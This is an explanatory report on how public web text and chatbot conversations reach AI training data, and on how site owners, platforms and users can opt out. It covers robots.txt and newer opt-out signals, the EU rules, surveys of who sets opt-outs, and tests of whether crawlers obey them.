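# Withholding data from AI developers: effects on model quality, model values and public bargaining power

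## How public data reaches an AI model and how people can refuse it

Data withholding means deliberately keeping material out of the training of artificial intelligence (AI) models. People, site owners and online platforms can all do it. For example, a chatbot user can opt out in the settings, a newspaper can block the programs that collect web pages, and an illustrator can take a portfolio offline. Some people withhold data to protect their privacy or copyright, while others want something from the developer in return, such as payment or a change of policy.

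Refusal could work because large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, depend on text that the public writes. Such a model is essentially a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. The developer sets them by repeatedly having the model predict text and correcting its errors.

Developers mostly don't disclose which text they train their models on. The European Union's AI Act now requires them to publish a summary of it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that one stated aim is to let people exercise their copyright and data protection rights. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (August 2026) reports that its researchers found some of the summaries only by accident. Even a complete summary gives little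 detail. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 puts the text at more than 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and lists the kinds of source, but not how much text came from each.

The best guide to the amounts of data used in training is a fully open model. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data and the recipe for every training stage of a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit. Commercial recipes surely differ, so Olmo 3 serves only as a worked example.

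### The route of a news article

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a flood on its website. A crawler, a program that collects web pages automatically, finds it. The crawler may be run by an AI developer, as Anthropic's ClaudeBot and OpenAI's GPTBot are, or it may be Common Crawl's CCBot.

Common Crawl is a small Californian non-profit that has archived web pages since 2008 and gives the archive away. Its October 2026 crawl holds 2.16 billion pages. Its staff reject the common description of the archive as a copy of the internet. Baack (2024) interviewed the director and the main crawl engineer for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* and found that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, takes only a sample of pages from each site. The size of the sample depends on a score for how closely the rest of the web links to that site, so CCBot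 always takes a large sample from Wikipedia and a smaller one from a regional newspaper. Most of the text is in English. Some large sites are mostly or wholly absent because their owners block CCBot. Facebook has done so for years, and the New York Times later did the same to keep its work away from AI companies.

A paywall may not keep the flood article out of Common Crawl. PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* summarises an investigation by The Atlantic, which reported that many news sites send the full text first, then check for a subscription with code that Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, never runs. Common Crawl has called several of the magazine's claims false and misleading.

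According to Baack, more than 80% of the training tokens for GPT-3, the model from which OpenAI developed the first ChatGPT, came from Common Crawl. Common Crawl estimates that it supplies 70–90% of the training tokens for nearly all large language models, and Olmo 3, at 76%, falls within that range. But the organisation is estimating its own importance, and the largest companies also run their own crawlers, so the share of their training data that comes from Common Crawl could well be lower.

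Developers filter the raw archive before training on it. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls. They used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates reduced the number to 9.7 billion. They then used software to sort these documents into 24 topics and each topic into 20 grades of quality.

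The team used the grades to decide how often to include each page. In one example from their recipe, they dropped the worst 40% of pages and included the best 5% seven times. To choose the balance of topics, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures and calculated which mixture would score best on their tests. That mixture gave science, mathematics and software a much larger share than they have on the web. The table shows the resulting balance between sources. In the last column, a figure above 1 means that the model was trained on the material more than once on average.

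| Source in Olmo 3's pretraining | Tokens available | Tokens used | Share of mixture | Used ÷ available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.89% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.56% | 4.5 |
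| Scientific preprints | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.86% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |

Only about 3.2 billion documents made it into the final web portion, roughly one in eighty of those the team started with. Many of the rest were duplicates, but filters rejected many others. If a newspaper withholds an article that the filters would have rejected anyway, the training data doesn't change.

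If the flood article survives, it enters pretraining, the first and by far the longest stage. Olmo 3 worked through up to 5.9 trillion tokens, predicting each from the ones before it, and every prediction shifted the weights slightly. The article's contribution is spread across weights that all the other documents shaped too. Taking the page offline afterwards does not change a model that has already been trained, and training a new one is expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training Olmo 3, which is small by commercial standards, took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised chips and would cost $2.75 million at rental prices.

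The next stage, which the team call midtraining, is shorter. It uses 100 billion tokens of selected material, much of it written by other AI models. For some of this synthetic text, the team had models turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions and Wikipedia passages into reading exercises. The Wikipedia exercises make up 3% of midtraining, while Wikipedia makes up only 0.04% of pretraining, so a source's share of one stage can greatly understate its role in training as a whole. A developer could treat the flood article the same way, and the resulting questions would no longer be found at the newspaper's web address.

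The article can also reach a model through retrieval. When a reader asks a chatbot about the flood months later, the system fetches the newspaper's page and adds its text to the model's input for that one answer. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights or require training on the article, so a newspaper can keep its work out of training and still supply it through retrieval.

### The route of a conversation

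What people type into a chatbot can also become training data. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), an analysis of 28 policy documents from six chatbot developers, found that all six train on users' chats. OpenAI and Microsoft described ways to opt out, while Google and Meta gave no clear route. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would move to training on chats unless the user opts out. According to the company's 2026 summary, it may train on chats if the user has allowed it or has sent feedback, for instance by pressing a thumbs-up button.

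Chats are most obviously useful in post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves. In Olmo 3's post-training, the model first imitates example answers, then learns from pairs of answers in which one is better than the other. The third step is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Users can supply the questions for any of these steps, and their ratings can mark one answer as better than another. Anthropic lists prompts and preference data among its training material but does not specify how much of either comes from customers. Alternatives to customer data include its own employees' conversations, paid-for datasets and synthetic text, which made up much of Olmo 3's post-training data.

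Conversations can also affect pretraining indirectly. Ettinger and colleagues trained a classifier to grade web pages for quality, using examples of good text that included WildChat, a public collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot. The flood article's grade therefore depended partly on how closely it resembled those conversations.

### Alignment, and whose values

Alignment means that a model's values and behaviour match those intended for it. This definition doesn't specify whose intentions count. A model may do exactly what its developer wants and still serve many people's values badly, so an assessment of alignment should ask whose values were intended as well as whether the model matches them.

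Baack argues that training data affects how a model behaves and whom its applications are likely to empower. Filtering shows how this might happen. The makers of C4, a popular filtered version of Common Crawl, dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. They meant to remove pornography, but also removed harmless writing from LGBTQIA+ communities. The makers of another version, Pile-CC, judged quality by resemblance to pages that Reddit users, a fairly uniform group, had upvoted. The dataset makers chose these filters, but refusals could also skew the data if the people who refuse differ from those who don't.

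Common Crawl's director told Baack that the way to change a model's behaviour is to intervene where people use the data, not to remove web pages. This argument has some merit, because post-training comes later and acts on behaviour directly. A developer may therefore be able to correct a bias in the web text, or introduce one of its own.

### The levers

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives the name "data leverage" to the power that people have over a company because its technology depends on data they produce. People use this power when they harm that technology or help a competitor's through their data, or credibly threaten to do either. The paper describes three levers.

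People can withhold or delete data. Withholding needs little legal support, but a small group has little effect, because losing a few users barely affects a company with billions. To delete data, people need a legal right to do so and some assurance that the company will not keep a model trained on the deleted data, a practice the paper calls data laundering. One precedent for such assurance is a 2021 case in which the US Federal Trade Commission made a company delete both its customers' photos and the facial recognition models it had trained on them.

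People can also poison data by altering or planting it so that a model learns something wrong. A small group may do a lot of damage this way. But poisoning takes more skill than withholding data and may be illegal, and a company that spots the bad data can remove it, which has the same effect as if people had withheld their data. The remaining option is to give data to a competitor, which demands the least of people because they can keep using the original product.

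Vincent and colleagues call any withholding or deletion of data a data strike, even by one person. Smart (2021), in *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning*, more usefully separates data strikes from individual privacy protection. Installing a tracker blocker protects a person's own privacy, whereas a data strike is a kind of boycott in which people withhold data together to pressure a company.

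The 2021 framework mainly addressed search engines and recommendation systems, where the valuable data was clicks and ratings. For language models, Nicholas Vincent's *Back to the basics of data leverage* (2026) separates a person's content, such as articles and posts, from their usage data, such as chats, and asks who may use each for training, retrieval and evaluation (testing how good a model is). Vincent concedes that one person's data now counts for less because training sets have grown so large. But he argues that models have also spread into specialised fields where perhaps ten people in the world can judge the answers, which gives those people a strong bargaining position.

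### Who can refuse

The available ways to withhold data depend on who is withholding it. Individual users can control their usage data through their chatbot settings and choice of product. They have less control over their old forum posts, which are on someone else's website.

Novelists, photographers and programmers also have difficulty keeping their work out of training data, because they often publish through other people's servers. Printed work can be used too, since Anthropic's training data includes "acquired physical texts". Creators can withhold new work or alter it before posting, but otherwise they have to persuade a publisher or host to act.

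Site owners, such as the newspaper, control a server, so they can block crawlers or ask them to stay away through robots.txt, a file that crawlers can ignore. Neither method covers copies on other sites. When Ettinger and colleagues found near-identical documents on several sites, they kept the one that a crawler had fetched most recently. If the newspaper's own page had been missing, they could have kept a republished copy instead.

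Platforms such as Reddit and Facebook hold the work of millions of people, and one decision by the company covers all of it. Platforms therefore have the most power to refuse AI developers, but they are the least representative of the people whose data is being withheld. A platform may refuse on its users' behalf, or sell a licence to what they wrote, without asking them.

### The five links

A person who only wants to stay out of a model succeeds once their data is missing from it, but a data strike depends on a sequence of five steps and can fail at any of them.

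1. Someone sets the signal. The newspaper lists the crawlers it refuses, or the reader switches off training. This fails when the person who objects does not control the setting, or does not know that it exists.
2. The developer obeys. Anthropic states that ClaudeBot respects robots.txt "where appropriate", and outsiders cannot easily see what a company's crawlers do with the pages they fetch.
3. The data is missing. An obedient developer may still have the flood article from an earlier crawl, a purchased dataset or another site's copy.
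4. The model changes. For that, the missing material must be something that the filters would have kept and that the remaining text cannot replace.
5. The developer responds. It may pay or change its policy, but it may also buy similar text from someone else, generate a substitute, or decide that it can live with a slightly worse model.

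## Setting an opt-out: what the signals say and who sets them

A website owner who wants to refuse AI developers must first decide which uses to refuse. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, distinguishes four uses: training a model, indexing pages for web search, building AI answers from a search index, and fetching a page when someone asks a chatbot about it. Most controls cover only one or two of these.

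### Rules for named crawlers

Owners most often use robots.txt. The file consists of groups, each of which starts with the names of one or more crawlers and then lists the paths that they may or may not fetch. A crawler should follow the group that names it. If no group does, it should follow the group headed by an asterisk, which covers everyone else. The regional newspaper might publish this:

```
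User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: Google-Extended
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
Disallow: /subscribers/
```

Every path on a site begins with a slash, so `Disallow: /` in the first group closes the whole site to the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic and Common Crawl. The newspaper needs the CCBot line because developers also train on Common Crawl's archive.

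Google-Extended is a setting, not a separate crawler. Googlebot fetches the pages, and Google checks the Google-Extended group to find out how it may use them. Sasson (2026) explains in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that this one setting covers both the training of future Gemini models and "grounding", the industry's term for retrieval from a search index. An owner therefore cannot refuse the training and keep the grounding.

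OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results. OpenAI treats it as independent of GPTBot, according to Search Engine World's *Tracking OpenAI*, so a site can allow one and block the other. But because OAI-SearchBot has its own group, it ignores the last group, and the newspaper has mistakenly allowed it into the subscribers' pages. Repeating the `/subscribers/` line in the OAI-SearchBot group would fix this.

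The last group applies to every crawler that the file doesn't name. It disallows the subscribers' pages and adds a Content Signal, a newer kind of line for stating a preference about how content is used. The table shows the effect of the whole file if every company follows its own published rules.

| Use | What decides it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training by OpenAI and Anthropic | GPTBot and ClaudeBot lines | Refused |
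| New Common Crawl archives | CCBot line | Refused |
| Gemini training and grounding | Google-Extended group | Refused |
| ChatGPT search | OAI-SearchBot group | Open, subscribers' pages included |
| Google and Bing search | Asterisk group | Open, except subscribers' pages |
| Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode | A setting in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners | Open |
| Training by Microsoft | NoArchive and NoCache tags on each page | Open |
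| A ChatGPT user asks about a page | Nothing in robots.txt | Open |
| Training by any other developer | Asterisk group | Pages open, with a request not to train |

Google introduced the Search Console setting in June 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Gives Sites AI Search Opt-Out*, noted that site owners did not yet have the click data to judge what they would lose by opting out.

Pages fetched at a user's request are harder to withhold. According to Fox, most programs that fetch these pages ignore robots.txt. *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI dropped its commitment to follow the file for ChatGPT-User, its program for fetching such pages. To keep ChatGPT-User out, an owner has to configure the server to answer its requests with an error message.

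Websites that refuse AI crawlers by name often leave some out. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) surveyed websites in five European countries and found that between 20% and 42% of the sites that refused AI crawlers by name refused only one company's. Many also left out Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, by oversight or by choice. Only 18% of these sites in Hungary refused it, compared with 53% in Poland, the highest share of the five countries.

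### Signals that name the use

Several groups have proposed ways for owners to refuse "AI training" in general, so that they would not need to keep a list of crawlers.

Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between many websites and their visitors, introduced Content Signals in 2025. The line in the newspaper's file permits search and refuses training, and a third value can cover AI answers. But the line has no effect unless a developer recognises it, and Sasson notes that Google's software discards robots.txt lines it doesn't recognise.

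The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) is named after text and data mining, the EU legal term for automated analysis of large amounts of content. An owner can declare a reservation in a separate file, in a tag on the page or in the header that the server sends with the page. TDMRep was designed specifically for opting out of text and data mining, but almost nobody uses it. Lawenda found TDMRep files with an opt-out on between 1 and 173 domains per country.

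The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has had a working group on AI preferences for nearly two years. One of the group's drafts, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026), defines the uses that an owner can permit or refuse. Another provides a Content-Usage line for robots.txt and a matching header. Cooper (2026), in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, reports that the group has nearly agreed on what "AI training" means and provisionally agreed on what "search" means. Its members still disagree about how to define the use of a page in an AI answer.

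### The shared opt-out of October 2026

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, sent the working group a simpler proposal. Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, reproduces the example from his draft:

```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

The name on the first line stands for a use of the content rather than a crawler. The lines below it follow the usual format, so this owner refuses training on everything except the press kit. Kelley added a name instead of a new kind of line because much of the software that already reads robots.txt can handle an unfamiliar name.

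The asterisk doesn't include the group, so even a site that uses it to shut out every crawler has not stated a training preference in this form. The group only concerns what happens to pages after a crawler fetches them, so an owner who wants to keep crawlers off the server still needs the older rules or a network block.

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced their support for the signal on the same day, but none had started to honour it by then. Their plans differ in scope and timing.

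| Company | When it will honour the signal | How it will apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | From 1 February 2027 | Training only, with a separate setting for grounding |
| Google | Early 2027 | As a refusal of Google-Extended, unless the site has its own rule for that name |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Training; GPTBot rules stay in force, and OpenAI has not explained which wins in a conflict |
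| Anthropic | Work has started, no date given | Training |

Google's shared opt-out therefore also removes a site from Gemini's grounded answers. Schwartz (2026), in *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control*, quotes the company's assurance that sites that specifically allow Google-Extended can still appear in those answers. But the same switch controls training, so an owner who allows Google-Extended also lets Google train on the site.

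Microsoft offers finer control. An owner can refuse training and still let Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, cite the page, or can allow grounding in Microsoft's own products but not in the service it sells to other businesses. The NoArchive and NoCache tags that some owners now rely on will stop counting as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Sasson points out that Microsoft will ignore the old tags across a whole site as soon as it detects a new preference anywhere on it, so an owner who converts a few pages early leaves the remaining pages unprotected. From 15 December 2026, sites with the old tags can set a temporary grounding preference, which expires on 30 September 2027 according to Schwartz's *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (2026).

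The proposal has no official standing. Anyone can submit such a draft to the IETF, which receives more than 1,000 a year. Cooper thinks this may not matter, since a signal that the four largest search and AI companies read could become the standard in practice. She is more critical of the proposal for omitting a matching signal for search. Google and Microsoft, which handle almost all web searches, could have adopted one, and owners could then have written "search: yes; AI training: no" in a form that both companies had promised to read.

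Publishers' representatives have raised other objections. *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes Paul Bannister of Raptive, who called the signal "window dressing" because the companies have not promised to stop buying scraped material from third parties or using Common Crawl. Alex Springer, of the publishers' coalition SPUR, objected that the draft treats training as permitted until an owner refuses. Meta has not committed to the signal. An owner still loses very little by adding the three lines of text, provided that the existing rules for GPTBot, ClaudeBot and other AI crawlers stay in the file.

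### Blocking by default

Some publishers, including Reuters and Time, now block all AI crawlers except those they have approved, according to Southern's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (2026). This allowlist lets them refuse new crawlers without first having to discover each one. Blocking specific crawlers is already common in the industry. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, by the news media standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3% of the sites IPTC examined refuse CCBot in robots.txt and 38.5% refuse Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner ByteDance.

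Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, so a publisher that wants to enforce an opt-out can have its server, or a network company such as Cloudflare, block them before they receive the page. This works only against crawlers that the network can recognise. Fox warns that Cloudflare's "Block" option for AI training also stops Googlebot, Bingbot and Apple's crawler from indexing the site for search, presumably because those crawlers collect pages for several purposes. With the "Disallow" option, the publisher asks crawlers not to collect pages for training, and search indexing is unaffected. Blocking Googlebot also blocks the search engine Brave, which Claude uses to search the web.

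A site's owner may not have chosen to block AI crawlers. Fox advises anyone whose site no longer appears in AI answers to check with their hosting company, network provider and legal department, any of which may have set up a block. Since July 2025, Cloudflare has asked the owner of each new domain whether to block AI crawlers, so those owners make the choice themselves. Such blocks don't show up in a site's public files, so surveys of robots.txt miss them.

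IPTC now recommends thirteen opt-out techniques to publishers, including plain-language statements of rights, firewall blocks and notices embedded in PDFs. A large publisher can work through such a list, but a small organisation like a village football club probably won't.

### The European rule

In the European Union, an opt-out can have legal force. Article 4 of the 2019 Copyright Directive lets anyone, including a commercial developer, copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access to them. Under Article 4(3), this permission does not apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved the use in an appropriate manner, "such as machine-readable means" for material online. Article 53(1)(c) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to identify and comply with these reservations. Most of the largest American and European developers have also signed the EU's voluntary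 Code of Practice, which commits them to following machine-readable preferences.

Lawmakers and courts have not settled which signals count. According to Lawenda, Polish law requires a machine-readable format with metadata, while Slovak law prescribes no form. A Budapest court treated robots.txt as a valid objection in a case about a search engine. An Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, so naming a few crawlers may not be enough. The European Commission opened a consultation on acceptable protocols in December 2025 but had published no list by October 2026. The EU's Court of Justice had also not yet decided whether Article 4 covers the training of language models.

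### Who writes the opt-outs

The law treats an opt-out as a rightholder's deliberate decision. Early counts of opt-outs seemed to support this because they focused on professional publishers. By the end of 2023, 48% of the top news sites in ten countries blocked OpenAI's crawlers, according to a 2024 factsheet by Richard Fletcher of the Reuters Institute. The best-known study of the period, *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024), documented a rapid rise in restrictions on the sites behind three large training datasets. According to Lawenda's summary of the study, 26.5% of the 2,000 sites that supplied the most text had restrictive robots.txt rules, compared with 3.4% of a random sample from the same datasets. The impression that the web was closing to AI therefore came mainly from the largest sources of text.

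Lawenda, a researcher at the Poznan Supercomputing and Networking Center, studied the signals on ordinary websites and who sets them. He took every domain in Common Crawl's July to September 2026 crawls for Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany, added further Polish domains, and visited them all in October; 3,445,751 responded. He counted a site as opting out if it blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, used a Content Signal or TDMRep to refuse training, carried a "noai" tag, or stated its refusal in plain language in one of a few standard files. He left out sites that blocked all crawlers, because such rules aren't specific to AI.

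Only 45,837 sites, about 1.3%, opted out. Germany had the lowest rate at 0.70%, compared with 2.08% in Poland, 2.94% in Slovakia and 3.82% in the Czech Republic. These countries all apply the same directive, so the directive alone doesn't explain why Czech sites opted out at more than five times the German rate.

Lawenda compared robots.txt files with the templates that web platforms and hosting companies supply to their customers. Some vendors include an opt-out by default, while others offer a setting that the customer has to turn on.

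| Vendor | Who acts | Share of its sites with the opt-out |
|---|---|---|
| IdoSell, a Polish platform for online shops | Vendor opts out by default | 95.2% |
| Shoptet, a platform for online shops | Vendor opts out by default | 60.3% in the Czech Republic, 62.4% in Slovakia, 67.0% in Hungary |
| Cloudflare's managed robots.txt | Owner switches it on | 0.32% to 2.09%, depending on the country |
| Squarespace, a website builder | Owner switches it on | 0.19% |

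Shoptet's template produced 78% of all Czech opt-outs and 70% of Slovak ones. Lawenda calculates that without it, the two countries' opt-out rates would fall to 0.84% and 0.88%. In a statistical model that adjusts for each site's platform, the gap between the Czech Republic and Germany shrinks from 3.24 percentage points to 0.33.

Shoptet's opt-out was also new. Lawenda checked archived copies of 25 shops and found that the line had appeared on 23 of them between mid-August and mid-September 2026, most likely in a single update. When he opened a trial shop in November, the settings already allowed search and opted out of training, but left the choice on AI answers blank. Thousands of shops had changed their stated position on AI within a few weeks, possibly without any action by their owners.

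The comparison between defaults and switches is observational. Shoptet's customers run online shops, while Cloudflare serves sites of every kind, so the two groups may differ in how much they care about AI. Lawenda also identifies platforms from the same robots.txt file that carries the opt-out, so a shop that has replaced its platform's file is not counted under that platform. This probably exaggerates the effect of defaults, but it could hardly explain the whole gap between 60% and 2%. The timing of the Shoptet change also suggests that defaults have an effect.

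Opt-outs that owners wrote themselves are scarcer still. In Germany, 58% of the opt-outs came from files unique to one site, but checks across the five countries suggested that software had generated 43% of such files. When Lawenda ignored trivial differences between files, such as the site's own address, the share of sites with a unique opt-out file fell to between 0.23% and 0.44%. These percentages do not count every deliberate refusal, because some owners chose to switch on a vendor's option or a network block.

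### What Common Crawl's lists miss

Lawenda's main survey took its sites from Common Crawl's index, which rarely includes sites that block CCBot, so it missed many of the sites that refuse crawling. To measure this gap, he drew 10,000 domains at random from Slovakia's full public register and compared those on Common Crawl's list with those missing from it.

Among reachable sites, 2.94% of those on the list opted out, compared with 4.78% of those missing from it. Nearly all of the difference came from sites that blocked CCBot, since opt-outs that didn't mention it were about equally common in both groups. The true Slovak rate was about 4.30%, so the rate among listed sites was roughly a third too low.

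Common Crawl's Slovak list also overstated the share of opt-outs that came from vendor defaults, which was 71% on the list but only 30% in the random sample. The main reason is that Shoptet's line opts shops out of training without blocking CCBot, so they stay on the list. Cloudflare's managed file does block CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the sample that used it were missing from the list. A researcher who studied only Common Crawl's list would therefore wrongly conclude that platforms set most Slovak opt-outs. The other four countries don't publish their registers, so nobody knows how large the error is there.

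Counting only popular sites creates the opposite problem. Sites on Tranco, a ranking of the million or so most visited domains, opted out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones. Of the 131 German sites in the top 10,000, 31.3% opted out. A quoted opt-out rate needs to specify which sites it covers, because both 0.70% and 31.3% are correct for Germany.

### Whose choice a signal expresses

Lawenda calls an opt-out that a platform sets on its users' behalf "delegated consent". The term also applies when a platform sets no signal, because that leaves all its customers' sites open, which the customers didn't decide either.

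An unchanged setting doesn't show what a site's owner wants. A shop that keeps Shoptet's default may agree with it or may never have heard of it. Squarespace customers who leave the switch off may want to appear in chatbot answers, or they may not have found the right menu. About 1% of Shoptet shops carry a line that permits every use, which suggests a deliberate choice, but they are too few to show what the rest think. Lawenda proposes surveying site owners, which would reveal more about their preferences than another crawl could.

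The person who made the work may be further removed from the decision. If a photographer sells prints through someone else's shop, the platform writes the signal for the shop's owner, though the photographer holds the copyright. In a 2025 German case, the Higher Regional Court of Hamburg treated an image agency's reservation as the photographer's own, but that agency held a licence under a contract with him. It is legally unsettled whether a platform's default would count in the same way.

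Who set the signal makes little difference to someone who only wants their work left out of training, as long as developers obey it. It matters more in a data strike, because strikers must be able to offer to restore developers' access. Shop owners who don't know they have opted out can't make that offer, and a developer who wants their data would do better to negotiate with Shoptet. This concentration of control also gives campaigners an opportunity, because persuading one platform to change its default could withhold data from more sites than years of appeals to their owners, at least until the platform changes it back.

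Platforms could make the signal reflect their customers' wishes more accurately. Lawenda describes three designs: an opt-out by default with a clear notice, a question when the customer signs up, and no default. An opt-out by default would withhold the most material. Asking at sign-up would give the best evidence of an informed choice, and Cloudflare already does this. With no default, owners would have to make the decision themselves, and most never do.

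### Settings for conversations

Chatbot developers set the default in favour of training. The table draws on *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which covers the policies in force in May 2025 and Anthropic's policy change that September. Companies change these policies often, so users should check the current settings.

| Company and chatbot | Way to opt out of training on chats | Other terms |
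|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Nova | None specified | A notice in the chat window warned that staff might review and keep chats; the written policies did not mention training |
| Anthropic, Claude | Yes | Kept chats for 30 days after an opt-out, otherwise five years |
| Google, Gemini | Unclear | Trained on chats from teenagers only if they opted in |
| Meta, Meta AI | None specified | Also trained on posts, photos and captions, but not private messages |
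| Microsoft, Copilot | Yes | Did not train on chats from logged-in users under 18 |
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Yes | Excluded business customers unless they opted in |

Google's entry is unclear because the study's summary table credits the company with an opt-out, which contradicts its text.

Business customers generally got the opposite default. OpenAI, for example, did not train on an organisation's chats unless the organisation explicitly agreed. The companies could evidently have asked consumers first too, as Anthropic did until September 2025. If chatbot users behave like website owners, most will keep the default setting, although the study did not measure how many opt out.

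An opt-out for chats also doesn't cover other data that a company may use for training. Microsoft's policy allowed training on data from its search engine, its news site and people's interactions with its advertisements, and Meta could use its users' public posts even if they never opened the chatbot.

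## Checking whether an opt-out is obeyed

Chatbot users can't check whether a company honours their training setting, because the chats are stored on the company's own servers. Website owners, however, can set a rule for crawlers and see whether they follow it, because a site's server can log every visit.

Suppose the regional newspaper has refused all AI crawlers in robots.txt. Its log, in simplified form, might then contain these lines:

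```
09:14:02  192.0.2.10     /robots.txt   ClaudeBot
09:31:40  198.51.100.7   /robots.txt   GPTBot
09:31:41  198.51.100.7   /news/flood   GPTBot
13:05:30  203.0.113.99   /news/flood   Chrome on a Mac
```

Each line gives the time, the visitor's internet address, the file it requested and the name it gave. ClaudeBot requested the rules and left, as it should. The visitor named GPTBot requested the rules and took the article anyway, but it may not have been OpenAI's crawler, because any program can send that name, known as a user agent. OpenAI publishes the addresses its crawlers use, so the newspaper can check whether 198.51.100.7 is among them. If it isn't, the visitor was probably an impostor. The last visitor may be a reader with a Mac, or an AI company's program posing as one.

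This check is harder when a company does not publish its crawlers' addresses. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2024) examined 24 names that site owners can use to refuse AI companies. Amazon, Apple, Meta, OpenAI and Common Crawl published their crawlers' addresses, but Anthropic, ByteDance and Perplexity did not. For crawlers without published addresses, the researchers looked for other people's reports of the same crawler arriving from neighbouring addresses, which is weaker evidence.

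An apparent violation can also result from the site owner's mistake. About 1% of the sites in the study had errors in robots.txt, such as a path without its opening slash. Some crawlers also keep an old copy of the file for a while, so a visit soon after a change is weak evidence of a violation.

### Tests of crawlers that come unasked

To test compliance, Liu and colleagues built two small websites and linked to them from pages they controlled. One site disallowed all crawlers with an asterisk rule, and the other disallowed AI crawlers by name. The researchers monitored which crawlers visited from September 2024 to March 2025.

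Nine crawlers visited, and seven of them obeyed the opt-out file: Amazonbot, Applebot, CCBot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, Meta-ExternalAgent and OAI-SearchBot. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file and ignored it. ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it. The researchers couldn't explain that visit, because ChatGPT-User is supposed to visit only when a user asks, and they had not asked.

The best-known training crawlers obeyed robots.txt, at least on two sites with nothing valuable on them. Twelve other crawlers on the researchers' list never visited either site, so the test couldn't show whether they obey it.

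Results were less encouraging in a test where researchers varied the robots.txt rules on their institution's websites over 40 days and tracked 130 bots that identified themselves. According to the summary in *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), scrapers complied less as the rules became stricter, and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file. This is bad for anyone opting out, because a complete ban is the strictest rule. But the test covered many kinds of bots, so its results are consistent with good compliance by GPTBot and ClaudeBot.

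Figures from commercial monitoring need more caution. PPC Land reports TollBit's finding that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached addresses that sites had disallowed. TollBit sells publishers tools for managing and charging AI crawlers, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Low counts can also mislead, because PPC Land points out that a newer crawler may have few recorded violations simply because it is obscure. Presumably few sites have written rules that name it.

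### Artists who want to refuse

Even crawlers that obey opt-outs don't help people who have never set one. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, mostly professionals, recruited through artists' own networks. Over 97% wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59% had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, three quarters of the artists who hadn't heard of it said they would be likely to use it.

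Of the 38 artists who had a personal website and already knew about robots.txt, 27 had not used it, most often because they didn't know how. Nine had no control over what their file contained.

The researchers then looked at the websites of 1,182 members of two American artists' associations. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of those services, only the paid version of Wix let customers edit robots.txt, and none of the artists who paid for it had done so. Squarespace instead offered a simple switch, which 49 of its 293 artists (17%) had turned on. That is far more than the 0.19% of Squarespace sites that Lawenda found opting out in Europe, so artists seem to care more than most site owners. But the share is still far below the share who said they would refuse, though people who answer a survey about AI and art may be unusually worried about it.

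### Fetchers that visit for a user

In November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT and Meta's assistant to open pages on their test sites. Both read robots.txt first and obeyed it. The researchers also tested third-party apps inside ChatGPT and identified 23 crawlers behind them. One obeyed, one tried to read the file but had a bug, one usually skipped it, and the other 20 never requested it.

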